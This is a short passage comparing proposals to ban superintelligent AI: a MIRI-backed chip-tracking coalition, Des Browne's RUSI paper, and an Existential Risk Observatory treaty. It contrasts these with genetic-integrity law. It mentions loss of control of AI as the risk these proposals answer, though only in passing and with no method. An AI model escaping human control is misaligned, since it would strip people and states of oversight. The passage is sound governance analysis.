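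Proposals to stop superintelligence draw on arms control. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a coalition led by the United States and China to track AI chips and inspect how their owners use them, and they cite past restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), the former British defence secretary Des Browne also starts from nuclear weapons. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence development at home and then build a coalition for a global ban. He argues that a technology no one can control would strip every state of its sovereignty. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty under which states would pause AI development once their AI safety institutes judged its risks, including loss of control, unacceptable.

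None of these proposals uses genetic-integrity law as its legal basis. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, illustrates the fear of creating "successors rather than servants" with a fictional ban, the edict against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* universe. Campaigners have good reason to prefer arms control as a model, because it aims at survival and some of its treaties provide for inspections of places where banned weapons might be made. Neither the Oviedo Convention nor UNESCO's declaration provides for comparable inspections.
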